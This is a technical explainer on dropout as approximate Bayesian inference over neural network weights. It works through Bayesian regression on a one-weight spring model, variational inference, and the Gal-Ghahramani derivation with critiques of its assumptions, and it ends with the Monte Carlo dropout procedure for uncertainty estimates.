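# Dropout as Approximate Bayesian Inference and the Choice of Priors over Neural Network Weights

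## Bayesian inference over the weights of a neural network

Dropout switches off a random selection of a neural network's units at each training step. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced it in 2012 to keep large networks from memorising their training data. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) argued in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that training with dropout amounts to approximate Bayesian inference over the network's weights, and that the spread of the trained network's outputs over repeated runs, with dropout left on, measures how uncertain its prediction is. Judging that argument requires knowing what exact Bayesian inference over weights would look like and why it is infeasible for networks of any substantial size.

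### A network with one weight

A neural network is a function $f(x, w)$ of an input $x$ and a collection of adjustable numbers $w$, the weights. A small one with a single hidden layer computes

$$f(x, w) = \sigma(xW_1 + b)\,W_2 .$$

A neural network with one hidden layer multiplies the input by a matrix of weights $W_1$, adds constants $b$ called biases, passes each result through a fixed non-linear function $\sigma$ (often $\max(0, \cdot)$), and multiplies the outcome by a second matrix $W_2$. The outputs of $\sigma$ are the hidden units. Deep networks stack many such layers.

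Ordinary training looks for one good value of $w$. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over $w$ instead, and an example with a single weight shows how this works. Suppose we hang loads on a spring and measure a stretch of 1.2 for a load of 1 and 1.8 for a load of 2. The network is $f(x, w) = wx$, with no non-linearity, where $x$ is the load and $w$ is the stretch per unit of load.

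Before seeing any data, the experimenter chooses a weight prior, a distribution over the values $w$ might take. The usual choice is a Gaussian centred on zero with variance $1/l^2$, where $l$ is the prior length-scale, set to 1 here. This prior is crude because it gives half its probability to negative values of $w$, which describe springs that shorten under a load. Such a flaw is easier to notice for a spring than for the weights of a neural network.

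Next comes the likelihood, the probability of an observation given the weight. The standard assumption for regression is that each measurement equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise with variance $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the noise precision. Take $\tau = 4$, a noise standard deviation of 0.5. Bayes' rule then combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the distribution over weights after seeing the data $D$:

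$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\, dw .$$

The denominator $p(D)$ is called the evidence, or marginal likelihood. For the spring, everything can be computed by hand. The posterior is a Gaussian with precision (inverse variance) $l^2 + \tau \sum x_n^2 = 1 + 4 \times 5 = 21$ and mean $\tau \sum x_n y_n / 21 = 0.914$. The stretch per unit load is therefore about 0.91, with a standard deviation of 0.22.

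To predict a new measurement $y^*$ at load $x^*$, one averages over all weights in proportion to their posterior probability. The result is the posterior predictive:

$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw .$$

Here the predictive distribution at load $x^*$ is a Gaussian with mean $0.914\,x^*$ and variance $x^{*2}/21 + 1/\tau$. At a load of 1 the variance is $0.05 + 0.25$. At a load of 10, far beyond the loads the experimenter tried, it is $4.76 + 0.25$, so the prediction is 9.1 with a standard deviation of 2.2.

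The two terms in that variance are different kinds of uncertainty. The part that comes from not knowing $w$ is epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce. At a load of 10, it falls from 4.76 to 0.10 after fifty measurements at each of the two loads. The 0.25 is aleatoric uncertainty, the noise in the measurements themselves. More readings with the same ruler would not reduce it, but a better ruler would. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives an example of each. A photograph taken in poor light has noisy pixels whatever model processes it, which is aleatoric uncertainty. A model trained on a sine wave only between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ cannot predict the curve outside that range, so its epistemic uncertainty should grow there.

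Epistemic uncertainty in this sense is only uncertainty about which of the functions allowed by the prior and the likelihood is right. If the spring yields at a load of 5, no value of $w$ describes it, and after a hundred measurements at small loads the posterior predictive at a load of 10 will be narrow and wrong.

### Weight decay finds the peak of the posterior

Most networks have no posterior at all. Their builders minimise squared error plus weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights that discourages overfitting. This recipe has a Bayesian meaning, which takes three lines to show for a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise:

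$$\log p(w \mid D) = \log p(D \mid w) + \log p(w) - \log p(D)$$

$$= -\frac{\tau}{2}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(y_n - f(x_n, w)\big)^2 - \frac{l^2}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + \text{const}$$

$$\Rightarrow\ \arg\max_w\, p(w \mid D) = \arg\min_w\ \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(y_n - f(x_n, w)\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2, \quad \lambda = \frac{l^2}{2N\tau}.$$

Dividing by $-\tau N$ in the last step turns the maximum into a minimum. So ordinary training looks for the weights with the highest posterior density, provided the weight decay $\lambda$ matches the prior. A different penalty corresponds to a different prior. Williams (1994), in *Bayesian Regularisation and Pruning using a Laplace Prior*, argued for a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, and found that some weights then become zero during training.

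The peak of the posterior does not determine its width. For the spring, $\lambda$ is 1/16 and the minimum is at 0.914, the posterior mean found earlier. If the noise is ten times smaller ($\tau = 400$) and the prior ten times narrower ($l = 10$), the ratio $l^2/\tau$ stays the same, so $\lambda$ and the minimum do not change, but the posterior standard deviation drops from 0.22 to 0.022. Two people who train with identical settings and get identical weights may therefore be justified in having very different confidence in them. Practitioners usually choose $\lambda$ by trying several values on held-out data, which at best determines only the ratio.

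### Why a real network needs an approximation

The spring model has a closed-form posterior because its output is linear in the weight. With one hidden unit added, the model becomes $f(x, w) = w_2 \tanh(w_1 x)$. The evidence is then an integral over $w_1$ and $w_2$ with a tanh inside the exponent, which has no closed form. The posterior also has more than one peak, because flipping the signs of both weights leaves the function unchanged and so gives every peak a mirror image.

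With two weights, one could approximate the evidence by summing over a grid of 100 values per weight, which has 10,000 points. With a million weights, the same grid has $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$ points. The posterior predictive also requires an integral over all the weights, so it would remain intractable even if the evidence were known. All practical Bayesian neural networks therefore approximate the posterior.

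*Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Gal, 2016), the doctoral thesis that extended the dropout work, traces the first attempts to AT&T Bell Laboratories, where John Denker and colleagues put a prior over a network's weights in 1987. The first extensive study was *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (MacKay, 1992). MacKay found a peak of the posterior by ordinary training and fitted a Gaussian there, with a width set by the curvature of the log posterior. This gave error bars on the weights and outputs, and an estimate of the evidence. The evidence is low for a model so flexible that it spreads its probability over too many possible datasets. MacKay found that it correlated with performance on new data when the model suited the problem. This correlation could fail, and according to Gal one cause was a prior that forced the same width on every layer, which could make a good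 network with large input weights and small output weights look improbable.

**Variational inference** grew out of a rather different idea. In 1993 Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, imagined a sender who must transmit a trained network, together with its remaining errors, in as few bits as possible. Precise weights are expensive to send. Noisy ones are cheap, but the noise makes the errors larger and so costlier. Each weight therefore gets a mean and a variance, and training adjusts both. The cost of sending a noisy weight turned out to be the KL divergence from the weight's distribution after learning to an agreed prior. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution $q$ lies from another, $p$:

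$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \int q(w) \log \frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\, dw ,$$

and it is zero only when the two are equal.

In today's terms, one picks a simple family of distributions $q_\theta(w)$ with adjustable settings $\theta$ and looks for the member closest to the posterior. That sounds circular, because the posterior is the thing nobody can compute. The way out is the identity

$$\log p(D) = \underbrace{\int q_\theta(w) \log p(D \mid w)\, dw - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\theta(w) \,\|\, p(w)\big)}_{\text{evidence lower bound}} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\theta(w) \,\|\, p(w \mid D)\big).$$

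The left side does not depend on $\theta$, so raising the evidence lower bound shrinks the last term, the distance to the true posterior, by the same amount. The bound involves only the likelihood and the prior. Its first part, the expected log-likelihood, is higher when the weights explain the data well, and its second part penalizes distance from the prior.

The quality of the result depends on the family. Hinton and van Camp treated the weights as independent Gaussians, and a single Gaussian cannot cover both peaks of the posterior for the two-weight network above. Bayes by Backprop (2015) uses the same kind of family in modern networks, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that this doubles the number of parameters to train. Modeling correlations between weights requires a covariance matrix whose size grows with the square of the number of weights.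 Gal reports that the independent version often performed badly in practice, perhaps because it discards those correlations. Gal and Ghahramani proposed dropout as a way to get a usable $q$ without extra parameters.

**Hamiltonian Monte Carlo** draws samples from the posterior without assuming a shape for it. It treats the negative logarithm of prior times likelihood as a height over the space of weights, low where the posterior is high. The algorithm puts a particle at the current weights, gives it a random push, simulates its motion for a number of steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for errors in the simulation. In the long run, the samples follow the posterior. The rule only compares two points, so the evidence $p(D)$ cancels and never has to be computed. Neal (1994), in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, applied the method to neural networks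 and found it better than random-walk samplers. Each simulated step needs a gradient over the whole dataset, which takes a lot of computation, so researchers today mostly use the method as a reference for judging other approximations. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* reports that full-dataset runs from 2021 showed that approximations needing less computation were often far from this reference.

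**Deep ensembles** estimate uncertainty by training several copies of the same network from different random starting weights. They average the copies' predictions and treat disagreement among them as uncertainty. The copies usually fit the training data about equally well but make different predictions away from it. Training five copies takes five times the computation of training one. The method does not require a prior, although the weight decay in each run implies one.

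**Gaussian processes** put the prior directly on functions instead of weights. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A covariance function $K(x, x')$ gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. The spring model is an example, with $K(x, x') = xx'/l^2$ when $w$ has variance $1/l^2$. For regression with Gaussian noise, the posterior can be computed exactly, but this requires inverting a matrix with one row per data point, so doubling the data multiplies the work by eight. Neal showed in his thesis that networks with suitable Gaussian weight priors converge to Gaussian processes as the hidden layer grows. He also wrote that a network's prior over parameters "has no obvious relation to our prior knowledge", a difficulty that the spring example avoided.

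### Dropout as a regulariser

Dropout was invented as a regulariser, a method that stops a network from fitting noise in its training set, and it can be used without Bayesian inference. For each unit in a hidden layer, training randomly draws a 1 with keep probability $p$ and a 0 otherwise, then multiplies the unit's output by the result. For example, suppose $p = 0.5$ and the layer's outputs for some input are $(0.8,\ 0.3,\ 1.5,\ 0.6)$. If the draws give the mask $(1, 0, 1, 0)$, the next layer receives $(0.8,\ 0,\ 1.5,\ 0)$. The gradient step uses the same mask, and the next input gets a new one. Some papers and software instead use $p$ for the probability of dropping a unit.

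After training, ordinary dropout keeps every unit and multiplies each output by $p$, so the next layer receives $(0.4,\ 0.15,\ 0.75,\ 0.3)$, the average over masks. Most implementations instead divide the outputs by $p$ during training and use the trained network unchanged, which has the same effect. Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee (2019), in *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, report that the original recommendation was to drop 20% of the inputs, half of the hidden units, and none of the outputs.

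Hinton and colleagues offered two reasons why dropout helps. First, a unit has to be useful by itself when its neighbours may be missing, which reduces what they called co-adaptation. Second, four units have $2^4 = 16$ possible masks, so training with dropout resembles training 16 overlapping networks that share weights, and the final scaled network approximates their average with little computation. The posterior predictive also averages over many models, weighting each by its plausibility. Maeda (2014), in *A Bayesian encourages dropout*, points out that Hinton and colleagues already regarded dropout as a kind of approximate Bayesian learning in their 2012 paper. They did not explain how far it was from exact Bayesian learning.

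*Fast dropout training* (Wang and Manning, 2013) aimed mainly to speed up dropout. Under dropout, a unit's input is a sum of many terms, each randomly kept or dropped, so by the central limit theorem it is roughly Gaussian. Wang and Manning sampled from that Gaussian, or integrated over it, instead of drawing masks, and trained about ten times faster. They also showed that this Gaussian form of dropout optimises a lower bound on the marginal likelihood of the data.

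Maeda took the binary masks themselves as the unknown quantity. In this reading the mask $z$ has a prior and a posterior, while the weights $\theta$ are fixed settings to tune, and the evidence lower bound becomes

$$\log p(D \mid \theta) \ \geq\ \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{q(z)}\big[\log p(y_n \mid x_n, z, \theta)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z) \,\|\, p(z)\big).$$

If $q(z)$ equals the prior $p(z)$, the KL term vanishes, and maximising what remains with random examples and random masks is exactly dropout training. But $q$ is supposed to approximate a posterior, and here it stays equal to the prior however much data arrive. To address this, Maeda also learned the dropout rate, either one rate for all features or one for each. Learning the rate gave better results on an artificial classification problem with 1,000 input features, of which only 100 carried any information about the label, and that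 information was weak.

For prediction, though, Maeda replaced the random masks with their average and ran the network once. The submodels may disagree sharply about a given input, and a single averaged pass hides that disagreement.

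## How dropout training becomes variational inference

Maeda treated the dropout masks as the unknown quantity and the weights as parameters to tune. Gal and Ghahramani instead treated the weights as unknown, gave them a Gaussian prior, and used the masks only to build the approximating distribution $q$. With their choice of $q$, the evidence lower bound becomes the standard loss for training with dropout and weight decay, up to a constant factor and terms that do not affect the trained weights.

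### From dropped units to random weights

Dropout applies noise to the units, whereas Bayesian inference needs a distribution over the weights. However, noise on the units can be rewritten as noise on the weights. In the four-unit layer of the previous section, the mask $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ turned the outputs $(0.8, 0.3, 1.5, 0.6)$ into $(0.8, 0, 1.5, 0)$. The network then multiplies these outputs by a weight matrix with one row per unit. Zeroing the second and fourth outputs has the same effect as zeroing the second and fourth rows of the matrix instead.

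For a network with one hidden layer, and masks $z_1$ on the inputs and $z_2$ on the hidden units, this gives

$$\hat y = \sigma(xW_1 + b)\,W_2, \qquad W_1 = \mathrm{diag}(z_1)\,M_1, \quad W_2 = \mathrm{diag}(z_2)\,M_2,$$

where $\mathrm{diag}(z)$ is a matrix with the mask on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the ordinary matrices that training adjusts. $W_1$ and $W_2$ are random, because the masks are. A network that trains with dropout therefore draws a new set of weights on every pass, and its loss is

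$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dropout}} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert y_n - \hat y_n \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert M_1 \rVert^2 + \lambda_2 \lVert M_2 \rVert^2 + \lambda_3 \lVert b \rVert^2 ,$$

with a new pair of masks for each data point $n$. The derivation has to produce this expression from a prior, a likelihood and a $q$.

### The derivation for one hidden layer

The prior gives every weight an independent Gaussian $N(0, 1/l^2)$. Gal calls $l$ a length-scale because it has the units of the inputs. Drawing the input weights from $N(0, 1/l^2)$ is the same as drawing them from $N(0, 1)$ and dividing the inputs by $l$, so if the inputs change from metres to centimetres, $l$ has to go from 1 to 100 to express the same belief. In a network whose hidden units compute sines, the input weights are frequencies, so a long length-scale makes slowly varying functions likely and a short one makes erratic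 functions likely.

Next comes $q$. Let $w$ be one row of a weight matrix, which contains all the weights leaving one unit, and let $m$ be the matching row of $M_1$ or $M_2$. Gal and Ghahramani gave each row a mixture of two narrow Gaussians,

$$q(w) = p\, N(m, s^2 I) + (1 - p)\, N(0, s^2 I),$$

one centred on $m$ and one on zero. The keep probability $p$ is whatever the user has set, and training adjusts only $m$. The biases get a single narrow Gaussian centred on $b$.

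This $q$ differs in two ways from the independent Gaussians that Hinton and van Camp used. First, the weights in a row are correlated because they share one coin flip. For example, two weights in the same row with fitted values 2 and −1 have covariance $p(1-p) \times 2 \times (-1) = -0.18$ when $p = 0.9$. Second, the method doesn't learn a separate width for each weight. For small $s$, a weight's standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,|m|$, or $0.3|m|$ at $p = 0.9$, whatever the data. This avoids doubling the number of parameters, but it also severely restricts what $q$ can represent.

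The expected log-likelihood in the evidence lower bound is a sum over data points,

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \int q(W) \log p(y_n \mid x_n, W)\, dW ,$$

and each integral is an average over $q$, so a single draw from $q$ gives an unbiased estimate of it. To make the draw, one flips a coin for each row and adds a little Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, so that $W = \mathrm{diag}(z)M + s\epsilon$. The coin flips do not depend on $M$, which means that ordinary backpropagation through the sampled network gives an unbiased gradient. Each data point can have its own draw because the bound is a sum with one integral per point. Dropout software already works this way. With Gaussian noise of precision $\tau$, each term is $-\frac{\tau}{2}\lVert y_n - \hat y_n\rVert^2$ plus a constant.

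The KL term is harder. For one row with $K$ weights it splits into the entropy of $q$ (a measure of how spread out $q$ is), with a minus sign, and the average of $-\log p(w)$ under $q$. The average is easy, because the mean squared length of $w$ under $q$ is exactly $p\lVert m \rVert^2 + Ks^2$. The entropy of a mixture of Gaussians has no closed form. But if the two bumps do not overlap, it is the entropy of one bump plus the entropy of the coin flip, $h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$. This gives

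$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{p\,l^2}{2}\lVert m \rVert^2 + \frac{K}{2}\big(l^2 s^2 - \log(l^2 s^2) - 1\big) - h(p).$$

Only the first term contains $m$, and it is a weight decay penalty. The factor $p$ appears because $q$ places the row at $m$ only with probability $p$. Otherwise the row is near zero, where the prior density is highest.

Gal and Ghahramani argued for the no-overlap assumption by taking the rows to be long and their fitted values to be normally distributed. In *Variational Bayesian dropout*, Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) objected that training determines the fitted values, so we cannot assume their distribution, and that the usual initialisation keeps the norm of the vector $m$ roughly constant however many entries it has. The argument also cannot apply to the last layer of a network with a single output, where each row has one entry.

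The conclusion does not need either assumption. Overlap can lower the entropy of the mixture by at most $h(p)$, so the approximate KL is too small by at most $h(p)$ per row, which is 0.33 at $p = 0.9$. As $s$ shrinks, any non-zero $m$ becomes many multiples of $s$ away from zero, so the error vanishes. Hron and colleagues proved a more general version, in which the limit gives the same weight decay penalty without the assumptions they had criticised.

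The last step lets $s$ go to zero. The added noise $s\epsilon$ disappears and a draw from $q$ becomes exactly $\mathrm{diag}(z)M$, the masked weights of dropout. (The term $-\log(l^2s^2)$ goes to infinity at the same time, which has no effect on the gradient for $m$ but puts the bound itself in doubt.) What remains of the evidence lower bound is

$$-\frac{\tau}{2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lVert y_n - \hat y_n \rVert^2 - \frac{p_1 l^2}{2}\lVert M_1 \rVert^2 - \frac{p_2 l_2^2}{2}\lVert M_2 \rVert^2 - \frac{l_b^2}{2}\lVert b \rVert^2 ,$$

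where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the keep probabilities for the inputs and the hidden units, and the output weights and the biases have their own length-scales $l_2$ and $l_b$. Dividing by $-\tau N$ turns this into the dropout loss, with

$$\lambda_1 = \frac{p_1\, l^2}{2N\tau}$$

and corresponding values for $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$. The bias penalty has no factor $p$, because nothing drops the biases.

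Gal reached the same result by comparing the two training procedures directly. Both pick a random batch of data, draw a mask for each example, compute a gradient and take a step. Their updates differ by an overall factor of $1/(N\tau)$, which a change of learning rate absorbs, and in the penalty, where variational inference uses the gradient of the KL divergence and dropout training uses the gradient of the weight decay. Gal calls the requirement that these two gradients match the KL condition. Other ways of injecting noise fit the same scheme if some prior meets this condition. For example, *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2015) multiplies units by Gaussian noise and uses a prior that is uniform in $\log|w|$. The KL term then does not depend on the fitted weights, so there is no weight decay.

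The spring from the previous section allows a check by hand. Nobody would use dropout on a model with one weight, but every quantity is then computable. Averaged over masks, the squared error at load $x$ is

$$(y - pmx)^2 + p(1-p)\,m^2x^2 .$$

With $p = 0.9$, $l = 1$, $\tau = 4$ and two measurements, the identity gives $\lambda = 0.9/16 = 0.056$, and the loss has its minimum at $m = 0.914$. This is exactly the posterior mean. If we forget the factor $p$ and keep the earlier value of 1/16, the minimum moves to 0.909, and at $p = 0.5$ the same mistake moves it to 0.873. (With several inputs the agreement is less neat. Gal solved the general linear case, and there the fitted weights differ from the posterior mean when the inputs are correlated.)

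Training has found the best $m$, and the resulting $q$ puts the stretch per unit load at 0.914 with probability 0.9 and at 0 with probability 0.1. The true posterior is a smooth bell curve around 0.914 with a standard deviation of 0.22. Both measurements show the spring stretching, so a 10% chance that it does not stretch at all is not a sensible belief. This $q$ is a poor match for the posterior, even though it is the closest member of dropout's family as measured by the part of the bound that depends on $m$.

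### What a weight decay setting implies about the noise

Ordinary weight decay already fixed the ratio of $l^2$ to $\tau$. With dropout the ratio also involves the keep probability, and solving the identity for the noise precision gives

$$\tau = \frac{p\,l^2}{2N\lambda}.$$

With a prior length-scale of 1, a keep probability of 0.9, 1,000 data points and a weight decay of 0.00045, $\tau = 0.9/(2 \times 1000 \times 0.00045) = 1$. The model therefore assumes that the observations have noise with a standard deviation of 1, in the units of the outputs. The table shows the effect of changing one of these values while holding the others fixed.

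| Change from the starting point | $\tau$ | Implied noise (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 data points instead of 1,000 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| Keep probability 0.5 instead of 0.9 | 0.56 | 1.34 |
| Prior length-scale 2 instead of 1 | 4.00 | 0.50 |
| Mean squared error as the loss, without the factor 1/2 | 2.00 | 0.71 |
| Software that divides the kept units by $p$ in training | 1.23 | 0.90 |

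The second row shows a problem that the training loss doesn't reveal. If someone collects twice as much data with the same instrument and retrains with the same settings, the new model unintentionally treats the instrument as noisier. Halving the weight decay to 0.000225 brings $\tau$ back to 1. The error matters when the network is used to estimate uncertainty, because $1/\tau$ is a term in the predictive variance.

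Classification has no $\tau$, so Gal and Ghahramani set it to 1, and the identity becomes $\lambda = p\,l^2/(2N)$. If weight decay stays fixed, changing the dataset size then changes the prior instead of the noise. With the numbers above, doubling the data moves the length-scale from 1 to 1.41. The assumed prior therefore gets narrower as the dataset grows, although a prior is supposed to be chosen before seeing the data.

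The last two rows of the table cover software conventions that change the identity. Many packages minimise the mean squared error itself, not half of it, and Gal notes that the factor 2 then drops out. The identity as Gal and Ghahramani wrote it also does not account for how most dropout code scales units. This code divides the surviving units by $p$ during training, so the weights it stores are $pm$, not $m$. A penalty on the stored weights corresponds to $\lambda p^2 \lVert m \rVert^2$, and matching this to the KL term gives $\lambda = l^2/(2pN\tau)$, with the keep probability $p$ now in the denominator. The two formulas differ little at $p = 0.9$, but by a factor of four at $p = 0.5$. In Gal's thesis, $p$ is mostly the probability of dropping a unit, so the identity has $1 - p$ where the paper has $p$. Using 0.1 in place of 0.9 makes $\tau$ nine times too small.

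Gal suggests choosing $l$ from the density of the inputs and a prior belief about how wiggly the function is, or tuning it on held-out data. People then compute $\tau$ from the identity, using $l$ and the tuned $\lambda$, so the noise level follows from a setting they tuned for accuracy.

### A deep Gaussian process or a Bayesian neural network

The derivation above treats the network as a finite Bayesian neural network. Gal and Ghahramani's first paper instead presented the result as approximate inference in a deep Gaussian process, a chain of Gaussian processes, each taking the previous one's output as its input.

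With one hidden layer there is a single Gaussian process. Its covariance function, written $k(x, x')$ here because $K$ now stands for the number of hidden units, is

$$k(x, x') = \int p(w)\,p(b)\;\sigma(w \cdot x + b)\;\sigma(w \cdot x' + b)\; dw\, db .$$

This is the average, over random hidden units, of the product of a unit's outputs at the two inputs. Gal and Ghahramani approximate the average with $K$ random draws, each of which gives one random feature. If $\Phi$ is the matrix with one row per data point and one column per feature, with each entry scaled by $1/\sqrt{K}$, then the approximate covariance matrix is $\Phi\Phi^T$. A zero-mean Gaussian vector with this covariance has the same distribution as $\Phi v$, where $v$ is a vector of $K$ independent standard Gaussians. So the function values are the outputs of a network with one hidden layer of $K$ units and random output weights.

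Gal and Ghahramani infer both the weights that produce the features and the output weights from the data, rather than keeping the feature weights fixed at their random draws. This is what they mean by a Gaussian process "marginalised over its covariance function parameters".

Folding the factor $1/\sqrt{K}$ into the output weights gives these a prior variance of $1/K$, so their weight decay becomes

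$$\lambda_2 = \frac{K p_2}{2N\tau}.$$

With a thousand data points, $\tau = 1$, a hundred hidden units and $p_2 = 0.9$, the weight decay coefficient for the output weights is 0.045, a hundred times the coefficient for the input weights. A wider hidden layer needs stronger decay on its output weights because the prior variance of the function would otherwise grow with the width.

The Gaussian process interpretation is somewhat useful because it ties the non-linearity and the weight prior to a covariance function, which determines how uncertainty behaves away from the data. Gal and Ghahramani conclude that dropout uncertainty is not calibrated, meaning that it need not match the actual frequency of errors, because Gaussian process uncertainty depends on the chosen covariance function and is not calibrated either.

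This interpretation is harder to justify for networks with more layers. Matching a dropout network with two hidden layers required giving the second Gaussian process a different covariance function, one that averages over random biases only, and estimating that average from a single draw. With the same covariance function in both layers, the second weight matrix would have been a product of two Gaussian matrices, which has a complicated prior and does not correspond to a standard network. The covariance function of the deeper layers was chosen to make the result a dropout network, and it would be hard to argue that it reflects anyone's prior beliefs.

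In *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) place the prior directly on the weights of a finite network instead of using a Gaussian process. With the same $q$ and the same approximation to the KL term, they arrive at the same loss. They don't need a random-feature approximation, because the finite network is itself the model. The derivation also covers convolution (sliding the same small set of weights, a kernel, across an image) and pooling, which may have no corresponding Gaussian process. *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks* (2016), which needed uncertainty estimates for causal predictions, gives its own derivation of dropout as variational inference over the weights and notes that "there is no need to introduce the GP construction".

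The direct reading is better to keep in mind because it uses fewer approximations and makes clear that the prior is an independent Gaussian on each weight.

### Exact and approximate steps

Gal and Ghahramani write that their results need "no simplifying assumptions" about how people use dropout. This claim concerns only the dropout algorithm, which their argument takes as it is, with its binary masks and weight decay. They do not claim that the inference is exact.

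Moving the noise from units to weights is exact, and so is the form of the expected log-likelihood. Estimating that term with one mask per data point is noisy but correct on average. The KL term is approximate at any fixed $s$. Its small error vanishes as $s \to 0$, but the KL then contains an infinite constant. The Gaussian process interpretation adds a random-feature approximation, whose error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$ in the first layer.

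The choice of $q$ matters much more than all of this. Their abstract describes a dropout network as "mathematically equivalent to an approximation" to a Bayesian model. The equivalence is between minimising the dropout loss and maximising the evidence lower bound over this particular family. The approximation error is the gap between the best member of the family and the true posterior, and the derivation does not bound it. One could derive a training procedure for a much worse family in the same way, and the equivalence would be just as exact.

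For this reason, Gal's conclusion in the thesis that a network already trained with dropout is a Bayesian neural network needs some qualification. Such a network does have a distribution over its weights, obtained by optimising a Bayesian objective. Whether that distribution resembles the posterior given by Bayes' rule is an empirical question, and in the spring example it does not. Gradient descent on a deep network may also stop at a local optimum, which adds another approximation, but this is true of every variational method for neural networks.

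### What the derivation requires in practice

For the weight decay to correspond to a chosen prior, it has to differ from layer to layer, though most people use a single value for the whole network. The original dropout recipe drops 20% of the inputs and half of the hidden units. With a thousand data points, $\tau = 1$ and length-scales of 1 throughout, the input weights need a decay of 0.0004, the output weights 0.00025 and the biases 0.0005.

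The correspondence still holds when every layer has the same weight decay, because one can always solve for the length-scales that make it hold. With a weight decay of 0.0004 everywhere, the output weights have $l_2^2 = 1.6$ and hence a prior variance of 0.63. Under the Gaussian process interpretation with a hundred hidden units, the variance should be 0.01, so the network's prior variance is about 60 times larger than in the theory. Dropout in a deep network with a single weight decay is therefore approximate Bayesian inference under some prior, but usually nobody has checked which one.

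*Deep Probabilistic Spatial Modeling for Multivariate Mixed-Type Responses* (2026), which fits networks to several kinds of outcome at once, does follow the derivation on this point. It replaces the KL term of the mixture with the same quadratic penalty and gives each layer $\ell$ its own weight decay, $p_\ell/2N$, which follows from the identity when $l = 1$ and $\tau = 1$.

The derivation also puts dropout before every weight layer, including the first. The original recipe for fully connected networks satisfies this, but when Gal and Ghahramani wrote, convolutional networks typically used dropout only in the fully connected layers at the end. In their appendix, they concede that dropout before every weight layer "is not used in practice". A layer without dropout has $p = 1$, so its $q$ is a single spike at $m$. A network with dropout in only some layers therefore has a distribution over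 those layers' weights and point estimates for the rest, so it represents no uncertainty about the rest. The biases are also point estimates, even when dropout is everywhere, at least in the main derivation.

So the result applies to those networks in a weaker form, as partial Bayesian inference. *Dropout as Approximate Bayesian Inference* slightly overstates the result's scope when it describes it as covering dropout "exactly as it appears in practical applications".

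Practitioners usually left dropout out of convolutional layers because it made test error worse there. Gal and Ghahramani attributed this to the practice of predicting with one pass through averaged weights. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), with dropout after every convolutional and fully connected layer, after only the fully connected layers as was usual, or nowhere. When they averaged 50 random passes at test time, dropout after every layer gave considerably better accuracy than the usual arrangement. With a single pass through averaged weights, dropout after convolutions did not perform well. This supports their advice to put dropout everywhere, but higher accuracy is not evidence that $q$ is close to the posterior, because averaging many different networks tends to improve accuracy whether or not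 they came from a good approximation.

Convolutions add a complication to the one-layer derivation. A convolutional layer applies the same kernel to every patch of the image, and ordinary dropout draws a separate mask for each patch. Gal and Ghahramani therefore give each pair of kernel and patch its own random variable, with a shared mean. Separate draws for separate data points were justified because the log-likelihood is a sum over data points, but the log-likelihood of one image is not a sum over its patches. With patchwise masks, the kernel can be present in one corner of the image and absent in another, which would not happen in a Bayesian convolutional network with a single unknown kernel. Drawing one mask per kernel and using it across the whole image would make dropout match such a network again.

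## Reading uncertainty from a network trained with dropout

Each run of a trained network with dropout on uses one draw of the weights from $q$. Gal and Ghahramani's method, Monte Carlo dropout, combines many such runs on the same input into a prediction with an error bar, without changing the trained network.

### From random passes to an error bar

For a regression network and a new input $x^*$, the procedure is as follows.

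1. Draw new masks for every dropout layer, run $x^*$ through the network and record the output $\hat y_t$. Do this $T$ times.
2. Average the outputs to get the predictive mean, $\bar y = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \hat y_t$.
3. Take the variance of the outputs and add the noise variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y^*) \approx \frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t^2 - \bar y^2 .$$

4. If the true value $y^*$ is known, score the prediction by its log-likelihood:

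$$\log p(y^* \mid x^*, D) \approx \log \sum_{t=1}^{T} \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\tau}{2}(y^* - \hat y_t)^2\Big) - \log T - \frac{1}{2}\log 2\pi + \frac{1}{2}\log \tau .$$

Each pass predicts a Gaussian of variance $1/\tau$ centred on its output, and the method mixes $T$ of these Gaussians. The variance of a mixture is the average variance of its parts plus the variance of their centres, which gives step 3. As in the spring example, $1/\tau$ is the aleatoric part and the spread of the passes is the epistemic part. Step 4 is the logarithm of the mixture's density at $y^*$. Software computes it with a log-sum-exp routine because the individual densities can be too small for a computer to represent.

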